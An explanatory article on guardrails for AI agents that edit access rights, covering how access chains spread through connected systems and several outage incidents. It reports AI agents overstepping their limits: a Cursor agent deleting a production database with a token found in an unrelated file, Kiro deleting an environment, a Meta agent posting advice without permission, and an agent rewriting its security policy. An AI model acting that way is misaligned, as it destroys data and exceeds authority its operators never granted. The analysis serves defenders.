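# Guardrails for AI agents that change access rights in organizations

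## How access systems work and what AI agents do in them

An access system is software that stores an organization's accounts, groups, roles and sign-in rules and uses them to determine who can open what. The industry calls this field identity and access management (IAM). For most of the field's history, people have maintained these systems by hand. An administrator adds a new employee to a group, a manager confirms every few months that the group still has the right members, and a help desk resets lost passwords. Since 2025, software makers have begun giving some of this work to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to gather information, choose a next step and carry it out through other software. Some agents only write recommendations, while others can make access changes. An access change is any edit to an account, a group, a role, a sign-in rule or a link between two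 systems.

Guardrails for AI agents that change access rights are the checks, approvals and limits that an organization puts around those changes. Ordinary permission checks help but are not enough, because a change can be permitted, correct and exactly what someone asked for, and still expose or disable a system several links away. This can happen because of how access systems reach their decisions.

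### From account to permission

An account is a record that represents one person or program. Administrators usually put accounts into groups, such as "payroll staff", and give each group a role, which is a named set of permissions. They seldom assign permissions to accounts directly, because thousands of individual lists would be impractical to maintain. Groups can contain other groups, so an account may get a role from a group two or three levels above its own.

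Sign-in rules are a separate layer that sets the conditions under which an account may sign in, regardless of what it may do afterwards. In Entra, Microsoft's access system, they are called Conditional Access policies. In one Microsoft example, a rule protects the payroll application of Contoso, a fictional company. The rule requires multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), makes people sign in again, and targets risky users who connect from outside trusted networks. Contoso's administrators first run the rule in report-only mode, which records what the rule would have blocked without blocking it.

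A service account is an account used by a program, such as a nightly backup or a job that sends salary data to the bank. If a sign-in rule requires someone to answer a prompt on a phone, a service account has no person to do it.

A payroll clerk, for example, opens the payroll application, which an outside company runs and which has no password on file for her. The application redirects her browser to the identity provider, the central service that signs people and programs in and confirms their identity to other systems. The identity provider checks her password and second factor, then evaluates every sign-in rule that applies to her, to this application, and to her device and network. In Entra, she has to satisfy all of these rules, and a single rule that blocks her keeps her out. If she passes, the identity provider issues a token, a short-lived signed statement of who she is that often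 also lists her groups. The payroll application verifies the signature, finds her record and opens the screens that her role allows.

That record existed before she first signed in. Many applications keep their own list of users, and a background service copies accounts and group memberships into it from the central directory. When an administrator adds someone to the payroll group, the service creates an account for them in the payroll application, and it disables the account when the administrator removes them from the group. One edit in the directory therefore causes edits in other systems that the administrator may never look at.

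Next the clerk needs last year's payslips, which are in a storage area on a cloud platform. The platform has its own roles, and an administrator has already mapped the company's groups to them. The administrator also set up a trust link, which makes the platform accept tokens from the identity provider. The clerk's membership of the payroll group therefore gives her temporary credentials for a role that can read the storage area, and the platform checks each request against that role and any explicit denial. Three systems have now made access decisions on her requests, based partly on the same group membership.

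An account's effective access is everything it can do once groups, roles, trust links and denials are taken into account. This access may not appear on any single list, and it can change from hour to hour. For example, Entra can grant a role for a limited time, and the December releases that Microsoft (2026) describes extend this to roles inside individual applications.

### An agent's own access and its power over other people's

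An AI agent signs in like any other program and has permissions for its own work. For example, a sales agent can read the customer database, and a support agent can open tickets. The power to change access is separate. It lets an agent edit the accounts, groups, roles and rules that other people and programs depend on. An agent may be able to read nearly everything in a company without being able to change anyone's rights. Another agent may only have permission to edit group membership, but that can be enough to decide who reads the payroll files. Unless something prevents it, that agent could also add its own account to the group that can read them.

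Much writing on agent security is about the access that agents themselves have. An article in The Hacker News, contributed by the security vendor Wing Security, describes a new hire with deliberately narrow permissions who asks his company's marketing agent to analyze customer losses. The agent queries the database under its own, much broader account and returns details about specific customers that he could not have opened himself. The problem was the agent's existing access, and nobody's rights changed.

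An agent's own access still matters when it edits other people's rights, because that access determines how far a mistake can spread. Microsoft warns that agents often accumulate broad permissions, which increases their "blast radius". Blast radius, or reach, is the set of accounts, resources and processes that a change or an identity can affect. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, which summarizes a survey by the access-security vendor Delinea, reports that an agent can inherit the permissions of whoever launches it, including privileges the employee accumulated over years in other jobs.

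Vendors now sell remedies for this. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions give an agent its own identity and only the authority an approved task needs, for as long as the task needs it. Amazon's cloud division has announced a comparable service, AWS IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026).

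An agent's own authority can be narrow. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings*, the manual for an agent that works on sign-in rules, lists eleven permissions. Ten only let the agent read audit logs, users, group memberships, roles, device settings and existing rules. The eleventh lets it create sign-in rules, and its name ends in "RO", which apparently stands for report-only. None of the permissions lets the agent edit a live rule on its own authority.

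### What deployed agents do

That agent, the Conditional Access Optimization Agent, is generally available in Entra. Every 24 hours, it checks whether an organization's sign-in rules cover the users, applications and agent identities that appeared in the previous day. When it finds a gap, according to Microsoft, it can propose requiring multifactor authentication, accepting only devices that meet company standards, blocking old sign-in methods, making high-risk users change their passwords, or blocking agents whose sign-ins look risky. It also looks for rules to merge. It examines four pairs of similar rules per run and treats two rules as candidates if they differ in no more than two conditions or controls.

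In one run, the agent can examine up to 300 users and 150 applications, and nobody can stop or pause a run once it has started. With a newer option, still in preview, changing a live rule also triggers a run. Microsoft gives the minimum interval between these extra runs as six hours in one paragraph and four in another. These figures limit how much the agent examines, not how many people a proposal affects. Merging two sign-in rules affects everyone either rule covered, which in a large company can be the whole staff.

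Microsoft has become more cautious about what the agent may do by itself. In August 2025, rahulpr (2025) wrote in *What’s New in AI for Security from Microsoft Entra?* that the agent could automatically create new rules in report-only mode, where they block nothing, and that customers with stricter change procedures could now switch this off. Automatic creation was still the default in January 2026. By June, the agent could not create any new rule, even in report-only mode, until an administrator turned that ability on. With the setting on, the agent can create rules by itself only in report-only mode, and a person must approve a rule before it takes effect. The rule can then be rolled out to the workforce in five steps.

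The agent has less freedom with existing rules, which it changes only after an administrator explicitly approves the suggestion with a single click. Companies that track their changes in ServiceNow, a widely used ticketing system, can have each suggestion filed there as a change request. The agent monitors the request and can make the change as soon as someone approves it. Microsoft, which makes the agent, reports that it finds an average of 26 policy gaps per customer per month and that 73% of the customers using it have made "meaningful improvements" in security. These figures don't measure how many people the fixes locked out.

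A second Microsoft agent only gave advice. It worked on access reviews, the periodic checks in which, as Microsoft's *Review access to groups and applications in access reviews* explains, a designated reviewer goes through the members of a group or the users of an application. ManmeetBawa (2025), in *The Microsoft Entra agent for smarter access governance*, called these reviews "often a checkbox exercise", with reviewers facing long lists of names. The Access Review Agent recommended approval or denial for each name and then talked the reviewer through the reasons in a chat. The language model wrote the explanation and held the conversation, but the verdict came from a fixed scoring formula. Microsoft lists seven inputs to it:

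- whether the user has signed in
- how closely the user is affiliated with the others who have the same access
- whether the account is enabled
- whether the person's employment has ended
- whether a job move was processed in the past 30 days
- what reviewers decided in earlier rounds
- the history of access requests, where the review concerns a package of access rights

None of the seven shows what would stop working if the person lost access. The final decision was submitted under the reviewer's identity, and the agent could handle at most 35 decisions per review. Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the preview on 27 March 2026, citing customer feedback, and put what it had learned into its ordinary review tool.

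Two further agents deal with accounts under attack. The Identity Risk Management Agent investigates up to 100 risky users per run. Microsoft states that an administrator must manually approve its suggestions and that it does not support automatic remediation. The Identity Risk Reduction Agent, which Microsoft put into public preview in November 2026, goes a step further. It finds users whom attackers have targeted and who lack a suitable sign-in rule, and recommends one. Once an administrator agrees, Microsoft's Perception security system creates the rule in report-only mode without changing the customer's existing rules. This counts as acting after approval, and a person must make a second decision before the rule is enforced.

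Microsoft's Guardian Agents, announced in October 2026, are the closest example of agents that act alone on live access. Help Net Security reports that they "recommend or apply containment measures" when another AI agent's behavior or risk changes, while people keep control of objectives and "consequential decisions". How much the Guardian Agents may do without asking a person therefore depends on which decisions count as consequential. Containing an agent will often be safer than cutting off an employee, but if the agent runs part of a business process, whatever depends on it stops when it loses access, as with a service account.

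Outside Microsoft, The Hacker News describes human-resources agents that grant and remove access across IAM systems, cloud platforms, business applications and remote-access networks, and change-management agents that approve requests and update live configurations. As described, both kinds act without human approval. The article names no organization that runs such agents, and Wing Security sells a product for monitoring them, so the article is better evidence of what vendors expect than of what companies use. In Microsoft's documentation, by contrast, a person must approve changes to the rules that govern employees' sign-ins.

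### How many organizations use them

Most adoption figures count AI agents of every kind. Microsoft (2026) says that organizations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its system for managing them, between May and November 2026, but it may be that few of these have anything to do with access rights. A survey by SANS, a company that sells security training, found that about three-quarters of organizations already use AI agents that require credentials, according to ITPro's *Enterprises are adopting agents faster than they can secure and govern them*. The survey figure covers agents that have their own access, whether or not they change access rights.

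In Delinea's survey, 42% of IT and security leaders said they had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended, Help Net Security reports. Delinea sells products to control such access, so it has an interest in that number being high. None of these counts shows how many organizations let an agent edit other people's rights.

### Too much access, and lockout

An access change can do harm by giving an account more access than it should have, or by causing a lockout, which takes away access that people or programs need. Microsoft's sign-in agent looks for signs of both. It flags rules with an unusual number of exceptions, which leave gaps in coverage, and rules with no exceptions, which Microsoft links to possible lockout. According to Gerke's *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle*, a newer Entra function produces daily reports that point out missing permissions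 as well as excessive ones.

An agent's job largely determines whether its errors lock users out or leave them with too much access. An agent that closes gaps in sign-in rules will tend to err by locking users out, and rahulpr concedes that with such rules "one wrong move can lock out users". A review agent that wrongly recommends approval leaves old access in place. An agent that handles both onboarding and offboarding can make either kind of error.

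A lockout is worst when it locks out the administrators, because the people who could undo the change can no longer sign in. Organizations therefore keep a few emergency accounts, known as break-glass accounts, and Microsoft advises customers to exempt them from sign-in rules in case of a misconfiguration. Customers can tell the sign-in agent to do this in plain English, for example by instructing it to exclude the "Break Glass" group from any rule that requires multifactor authentication. The exemption leaves some of the most powerful accounts in the company outside the rule, so they need protection by other means.

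Surplus access can go unnoticed for years because nothing breaks and nobody complains. People who cannot sign in call the help desk within minutes, but a program's loss of access may go unnoticed until the program next runs, or longer. For example, if a new rule blocks an old sign-in method that a monthly salary export still uses, the export may fail four weeks after the change, when the administrator who approved it has moved on to other work.

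## How one access change spreads through connected systems

An access change can expose or disable systems that the person making it never opened, because access passes from one record to the next in chains. These chains can be drawn as a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) connected by one-way arrows (edges). The nodes are accounts, groups, roles and resources (files, databases, applications). Each edge stands for one relationship: an account "is a member of" a group, a group "may act as" a role, an account "is copied to" another application, or a role "can read" a file.

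An account can use a resource if a path of arrows, of any length, leads from the account to the resource. The payroll clerk, for example, can read last year's payslips through three arrows: her group membership, the group's link to a cloud role, and the role's right to read the storage area. Rights pass in only one direction along an arrow. If the contractors' group is a member of the wiki group, contractors get the wiki group's rights, but other wiki users don't get the contractors' group's rights.

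A new edge gives every account that can reach its start a path to every resource reachable from its end. If 200 accounts can reach the start and 50 resources lie beyond the end, one edit can create up to 200 × 50 = 10,000 new account-resource pairs. The number is lower if some of those accounts already had access by another path. Deleting an edge removes a pair only if no other path joins the two. Removing someone from a group may change nothing because a second group gives them the same right, but the same edit may also cut off a program that had no other path. These counts are upper limits because a denial or a sign-in rule can block a path that the edges allow, so a full calculation of gained and lost access has to include denials and sign-in rules.

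No product stores the whole graph, because the directory, the cloud platforms and many applications each hold their own part of it. An agent that works inside one product can usually read only the edges stored there. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research company Forrester, says large companies will have agents running across different clouds, applications and platforms and will need to govern them "as one environment". She doesn't think the industry has fully solved that problem.

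### Routes from one system to the next

The simplest way for an access change to spread is through groups nested inside other groups, but products differ in how far the outer group's rights extend. Some products pass them through every level, some give them only to direct members, and some don't allow nested groups. Even a single product can apply nesting for some purposes and not others. A person or agent that assumes the wrong product's behavior will therefore mispredict the effect of a change.

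Syncing services automatically copy account and group changes from the directory into other applications. Each copied account gets whatever role the application's administrator assigned to its group, and the directory may have no record of what that role allows. These services often run on a schedule, so a change can take effect after the person who made it has checked the result. They also copy removals, and when an account is disabled, any scheduled report that runs under it may stop.

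A trust link carries a change in group membership from the directory into a cloud platform, where a different team often maintains the mapping from groups to roles. Someone who edits the group in the directory may not have permission to view the cloud roles that depend on it. Companies had begun to link systems this way long before AI agents. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) noted that applications on Amazon's cloud could recognize users from AOL and Yahoo and base their access checks on those identities.

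Several programs often share one service account, because that takes less work than setting up an account for each. If an administrator adds or removes a right for one program, the change affects all of them. The logs record the account's name, which makes it hard to tell which programs depend on it. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has a partial remedy for agents. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reports that AWS is previewing identities that distinguish between agents running under the same role, so that access policies and activity logs can refer to a single agent.

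SpecterOps (2025), which sells software for mapping access, states that nonhuman identities now outnumber human ones. In the 2026 SANS survey, 76% of organizations reported sharp growth in nonhuman identities, according to ITPro.

A change to a person's record can also change their access, because many systems use attributes in the record, such as department, location and job title, to decide what the person can open. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes a design in which the sign-in token carries an employee's department to an AI agent and then to the systems the agent queries. Databases and document stores can then return only that department's records. In AWS's example, sales staff need customer contracts and pricing strategies, while finance staff need invoices and payment records.

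AWS offers this design as protection. An attacker who manipulates the agent can still get only what the user could have opened, because the other systems enforce the limits. But the design also lets one field determine access in several systems. Suppose an agent that tidies personnel records changes the wrong employee's record from "Sales" to "Finance". When she next signs in, she can open the invoices but no longer the contracts, although the agent had no permission to edit any group or role.

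Some organizations also run workflows that start when a field changes, such as one that moves the person into a new department's groups. If an agent carries out one step, it may pass an error on to others. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, warns that faulty results can cascade from one agent to another.

A session can retain old rights after an administrator has removed them. If an administrator takes the payroll clerk out of her group a minute after she signs in, her token still lists the group. An application that relies on the token will let her in until the token expires. Shi and colleagues say that systems usually check a user's rights once, at sign-in, and then treat them as fixed. For the same reason, a new membership may not take effect until the next sign-in. A test right after a change can therefore show the old access still working and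 the new access missing. An agent that took this as proof that its edit had failed might make a second, broader edit.

### Two requests, both carried out as asked

Suppose a project manager asks an agent to give 40 contractors access to a project wiki. The contractors already belong to one group, and the wiki's readers belong to another. The agent has permission to edit the readers' group, so it adds the contractors' group as a member. The directory accepts the change, and all 40 contractors can open the wiki.

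Years earlier, when only engineers used the wiki, an administrator had put the wiki group inside the engineering group. In this company's directory, nested groups inherit rights. The cloud team later allowed members of the engineering group to act as a role that can read three production secrets, which are passwords or keys that the company's live systems use. Each contractor now has this path:

contractor → contractors' group → wiki group → engineering group → cloud role → production secret

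The edit added only the second arrow. The manager asked for 40 contractors to get access to the wiki, which is 40 pairs of account and resource. The edit created those pairs, but it also gave each contractor access to three secrets, which adds 40 × 3 = 120 pairs, not counting anything else that engineers can open. The damage can go further, because anyone who reads a database password can sign in as the account it belongs to.

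Every check worked correctly. The directory confirmed that the agent was allowed to edit the wiki group. When a contractor signs in to the cloud platform, the platform confirms that members of the engineering group may act as the role. Neither system had a rule that contractors must not read production secrets. The agent could have met the same request safely by giving the contractors' group its own permission to read the wiki, but it would have had to trace the chain of access into the cloud platform to know that this was better.

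The second request leads to a lockout. An IT manager asks an agent to delete groups that nobody has used for 90 days. On 30 September, the agent finds a group with one member, a service account that last signed in on 1 July, 91 days earlier. The agent has permission to read sign-in records and delete groups. The group fits the manager's description, so the agent deletes it, and the directory accepts the call.

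That service account runs payroll every quarter. On 1 October, it signs in successfully because the agent deleted only the group, not the account. The payroll database then denies its request because the account's right to read salaries came through the group. The run fails, and the payments do not go out.

The account was behaving normally. A job that runs on the first day of January, April, July and October has gaps of 90 days (91 in a leap year), 91, 92 and 92 between runs. A 90-day limit will therefore catch a working quarterly job before at least three of its four yearly runs. A longer limit would not catch this account, but it would still catch one whose job runs once a year.

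In the graph, the agent removed one node and the edges on either side of it, which broke the only path from the service account to the payroll database. The employees waiting for their pay are not on that path because they do not need access to the database, but they depend on a program that does. An access graph shows who can reach a resource but not who relies on the result, so that information has to come from another source, such as a job schedule or the people who run payroll.

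### Chains of access in a real network

The contractor and payroll cases are invented, but Dunagan and colleagues at Microsoft Research measured long chains of access in a real, unnamed organization with several hundred thousand users and machines. They focused on what they called an identity snowball attack. An attacker takes over one computer, assumes the identity of anyone logged in to it, uses that person's administrator rights to take over other computers, and repeats the process on each of them.

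Kerberos, a widely used sign-in system, stores a ticket on a person's computer after login so that the computer can request access to other machines without asking for the password again. An attacker who controls the computer can use the ticket without exploiting a flaw in Kerberos.

The nodes in their graph were machines, accounts and groups, and an edge meant that one node could control another. There were four kinds of edge:

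- a machine to an account that had logged in to it
- an account to a group it belonged to
- an account to a machine it administered
- a group to a machine it administered

The data covered eight and a half days in March 2007 and formed a graph with 351,919 nodes and 4,516,176 edges. About 3.7 million of the edges were group memberships.

The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those where at least one person had logged in, then followed the edges from each. An attacker starting from any one of 981 of these machines could reach more than 1,000 others. This calculation assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines, which may overstate the danger. So the researchers also examined 100 machines while assuming, in the defenders' favor, that every ticket disappeared immediately after login. From the median starting machine, the attacker could still reach more than 700 others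 within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

A few nodes accounted for much of the danger. Most groups were small and most accounts administered few machines, but some machines gave administrator rights to groups with thousands of members. The paper explains that this can happen when an administrator prepares a machine for a presentation before anyone has chosen the presenter, gives rights on it to a large existing group, and forgets to remove them. Dunagan and colleagues describe the overall problem as an "aggregation of locally reasonable decisions".

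The Heat-ray system proposes a small set of edges whose removal would split the graph into large separate parts. It values an edge by the number of shortest paths that cross it. An administrator marks proposals as worth cutting or worth keeping. The system uses those answers to estimate which other edges people need for their work, then makes new proposals.

The first round of changes reduced the number of dangerous starting machines from 981 to 453. It removed administrator rights from nine large groups and marked 69 automated scripts for repair because the scripts logged in to many machines with powerful accounts. The repaired scripts would instead use a temporary account on each machine. The team converted one script this way with fewer than 20 lines of new code. After ten rounds, 41 dangerous starting machines remained, 96% fewer than at the start. All ten rounds took less than three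 hours, including the time spent examining proposals.

The team compared this with simpler rules that ranked each group or account only by its immediate connections. One rule multiplied the number of members in a group by the number of machines it administered, then removed administrator rights from the highest-ranked groups. Another multiplied the number of machines where an account logged in by the number it administered, then restricted the highest-ranked accounts to one machine.

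| Changes made to the graph | Starting machines, out of 1,000, from which an attacker could reach more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Restrict logins by the highest-ranked accounts | over 776 |
| Remove administrator rights from the highest-ranked groups | over 503 |
| Both of these rules together | over 240 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

The rule for groups removed rights from 167 groups, slightly more than the 160 that Heat-ray identified. Heat-ray also changed scripts and logins, so it is fairer to compare it with the combined rules, which left about six times as many dangerous starting machines. An edge's immediate connections are a poor guide to its effect on the whole network. The same is true of the contractor edit, because a reviewer who looked only at the contractors' group and the wiki group would not see the production secrets three steps further on.

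The 96% figure comes from deleting edges in the graph and does not measure lockouts. To decide which changes people could work with, the researchers used guidelines based on their discussions with the organization's administrators. Heat-ray's estimates of whether a change was acceptable were wrong for 19.7% of the edges in the test sets, which the team attributed largely to how it had sampled the training data. The study covers a single organization, before most companies moved to the cloud, and concerns attackers rather than mistaken edits. Still, anyone at the start of a path can follow it, whether they are an attacker who broke in or one of 40 contractors an agent put there by mistake.

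Defenders now routinely use such graphs. SpecterOps's BloodHound maps accounts, groups and computers in Microsoft's directory systems and finds paths that lead to powerful administrator accounts. Defenders can use the map to decide which edge to remove, although it can also help attackers choose a path.

*Breaking The Attack Graph* (Simakov, 2018) uses a graph to detect attacks in progress. Its nodes are computers and its edges are sessions between them, each labeled with the user who connected. During a learning period, the method estimates how likely each user is to make each connection. It then builds a new graph every day, deletes the likely connections and searches the rest for suspicious shapes. A chain can mean that an attacker is moving from machine to machine, and a star can mean that someone is exploring the network from one computer. The method depends on a good record of normal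 behavior. If the learning period is shorter than three months, a service account that runs payroll every quarter may look suspicious when it runs.

### A default role that connected agents to each other

A product's default settings can create chains of access that nobody in the organization chose. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for running AI agents, each agent has a role that determines what it can access. In late 2026, the security company Zenity disclosed that the default role had been far too broad, extending to all AgentCore agents in the same AWS account and region. According to SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access*, anyone with one agent's credentials could list the other agents, inspect their source code and open their stored conversations with users. Zenity reported its findings to AWS in December 2025, and AWS did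 not fix the excessive permissions until September 2026.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found a similar problem in AgentCore's starter toolkit, which sets up a new agent and can create its role automatically. That role allowed an agent to read the stored memory of other agents. AWS advises customers to use broad deployment permissions only for development and testing, and to write narrower policies for production. But an organization that accepts a default role may never check what access it grants.

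Shared default roles also make the graph grow quickly. If 20 agents in the same account and region all have a default role that lets each one reach every other agent, there are 20 × 19 = 380 connections between them. Creating another agent with that role adds 40 connections, even if its creator never edits a permission.

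## What recorded incidents show

Researchers found the AgentCore problems by examining the product, but in four other incidents, live systems failed. Ordinary automation caused two of them, at Microsoft in 2021 and Google in 2025. AI coding agents were involved in the other two, at Amazon in 2025 and at a small software company called PocketOS in 2026.

### Two outages without AI

Azure Active Directory (Azure AD), the identity provider that Microsoft now calls Entra ID, signs each token with a secret key and publishes a list of matching public keys. Applications keep a copy of this list. When a token arrives, the application checks its signature against the listed keys and rejects the token if none matches.

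Microsoft uses an automated system to regularly remove Azure AD signing keys that are no longer in use. Its first analysis of the cause, *Preliminary RCA* (2021), reports that in early 2021 one key was marked "retain" for longer than normal because a complex migration between clouds still needed it. A bug made the automation ignore the mark and remove the key. The published list of keys changed at about 19:00 UTC on 15 March. As applications picked up the new list, they stopped trusting tokens signed with the removed key, and their users could not sign in. *Notification* (Turscak, 2021) lists Teams, Office, Dynamics, Xbox Live and the Azure portal among the affected Microsoft services. Other companies' applications that used Azure AD for sign-in also failed.

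Microsoft restored the list at 21:05, but each application had to fetch it again, and applications differ in how long they keep an old copy. Some storage systems kept the bad list until Microsoft pushed out an update that forced a refresh. Microsoft declared the incident over at 09:25 the next morning, 12 hours and 20 minutes after restoring the list.

A backup sign-in system did not help because applications still had to check the tokens it issued against the faulty list. Microsoft was also partway through adding protections to the process that rolls out changes to Azure AD. The first phase, which was finished, covered adding a key, but removing one was part of the second phase, due in mid-2021.

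The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025 began with a record about quotas, which limit how much of a service a customer can use, rather than permissions. But the software that failed, Service Control, checks both whether each request to Google's cloud is authorized and whether it is within its quota. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Ventrata, one of Google's customers, reprints Google's full incident report.

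On 29 May, Google added new quota checks to Service Control and rolled out the code one region at a time. The rollout did not expose the fault in the code, because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy record arrived, and none did. Two weeks later, one arrived with blank fields. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* quotes Google's early description of the record as an "invalid automated quota update". Google's database copied the record to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed repeatedly worldwide.

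Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes, they had turned off the faulty code everywhere, using a switch built in as a precaution. In some larger regions, the restarting programs all queried the same database at once and overloaded it, and one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google's status page was also down, so customers waited about an hour for a first notice. Customers who ran their monitoring on Google Cloud lost that too. Ventrata warned its users that web orders and payments might not go through.

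Google has promised to spread such data gradually. It also plans to make Service Control "fail open", meaning that requests go through when a check breaks. This does little harm for a quota, since at worst a customer exceeds it for a while. But a permission check that failed open would let in unauthorized people, so organizations can't simply apply this remedy to their access rules.

### Two AI agents with more power than intended

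In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on an outage at AWS two months earlier. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* covers both the newspaper's account and Amazon's replies. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person running them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

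Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the interruption was brief, affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It also says a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorization before acting unless a user configures it otherwise.

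These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon acknowledges that AI tools were involved but calls this a coincidence. Its statement doesn't mention the reported decision to delete the environment or give a duration. In both accounts, an engineer had permissions that were too broad. The engineer's role allowed the deletion and, if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose to carry it out. It is unknown whether an engineer with the same role would have deleted the environment.

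Amazon and the Financial Times disagree more sharply about a second incident. Employees told the newspaper that another Amazon tool, Q Developer, had also caused a production outage, and one employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon first replied that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then published a statement calling the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

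After the December incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. According to The Decoder, this seems inconsistent with Amazon's explanation. But the new rule makes sense whether an engineer or an agent made the mistake, because a second reviewer can catch either kind.

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use to handle bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, published an account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the day after the company lost its live database. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which is kept apart from live systems for testing. It found mismatched credentials and, although nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to fix the problem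 by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

The agent needed a credential for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It was an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to a service. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete storage. In practice, the token gave access to everything in the Railway account. The agent used one command, which took nine seconds, to delete the volume that held the live database.

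The next morning, PocketOS's customers had no record of the people who came to collect their rental cars. The company restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Businesses that had signed up since the backup were missing from the restored database, but the payment service kept billing them.

In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the company recovered the database in full. Leib (2026) writes in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane confirmed this. Accounts that describe the data as permanently lost rely on Crane's post, which he wrote before the recovery.

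Crane and Railway still disagree on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power over an account. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but conceded that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Except for a sign-in scheme for outside applications, the token types Abdelwahab listed limit where a token works, not what it can do there, so a token for one project might still delete that project's data. Crane also wrote that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the database, so the deletion destroyed both. Abdelwahab said that Railway keeps separate disaster copies offsite and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

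When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened. The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions that forbids destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code. The quoted wording doesn't cover deleting cloud storage, which is more drastic than anything it lists. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advisory and that the services it calls must enforce the limits.

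### The guardrail was already there, on another route

In each of the four incidents, the company already had a protection that might have prevented or shortened the damage, but that protection did not cover the way the action was carried out.

| Incident | Did the system permit the action? | Was the action correct on its own terms? | Missing guardrail | Where the company already had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
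| Azure AD, 2021 | Yes, removing old keys was the automation's job | No, the key carried a "retain" mark | Protected rollout of key removals | Key additions |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | Yes, Google's database accepted the record | No, the record had unintended blank fields | Gradual spread of policy data | New code, region by region |
| Kiro, 2025 | Yes, through a role that Amazon calls misconfigured | Unknown | A second person's approval | Normal practice at AWS, according to the Financial Times |
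| PocketOS, 2026 | Yes, the token covered the whole account | No, nobody had asked for a deletion | A delay before deletion takes effect | Railway's dashboard, with a 48-hour delay |

In the clearest case, Railway gave anyone who deleted a volume through its dashboard 48 hours to cancel, but deleted the volume immediately when a program sent the same command. Railway had designed its safeguards around the screens that people use, while agents often work through the programming interface. Since the incident, the 48-hour delay applies to deletions made either way.

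None of the four incidents in the table is a clear example of harm from a change that was permitted, correct and requested. At least three contained an ordinary error that a better check on the single action could have caught, by testing for the "retain" mark, testing for blank fields, or asking the user before the deletion. Google's outage comes closest to harm from a combination of changes. The new code did no damage for two weeks, and the blank record would apparently have done none without the new code, but both were defective. The two outages are therefore strong evidence that the effects of one small edit can spread very far, but much weaker evidence that harm can arise when every step is correct.

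### Access changes by AI agents themselves

Kiro and Cursor destroyed systems or data, but neither is reported to have changed anyone's access rights. None of the four incidents involved a cascade set off by an AI agent's edit to an access rule.

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyze it, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. The agent posted an answer without permission. The engineer followed its advice, which exposed large amounts of company data to unauthorized engineers for about two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. It confirmed the incident but maintained that nobody had mishandled user data, according to ThreatCluster's *Meta's AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure*. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* still describes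 the whole episode as alleged.

At Meta, a person made the change that exposed the data, and it is unclear whether they edited a permission or something else. The agent did not need any power over access for this to happen. Limiting what an agent can edit gives no protection when an employee with wider powers carries out its suggestions.

Something similar may have happened in Amazon's retail business the same month, when its website had four high-severity incidents in one week. The headline of *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes the crashes to "inaccurate advice" that an agent took from an old wiki. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon has said that only one of the incidents involved AI, that the cause had nothing to do with AI, and that its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". Nothing suggests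 that the incidents involved access rights.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, described a company that gave an agent its security policy, which the agent promptly rewrote on its own. The anecdote has too little detail to count as a recorded case. It is unclear whether the agent changed a document or rules that a system enforced, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such behavior.

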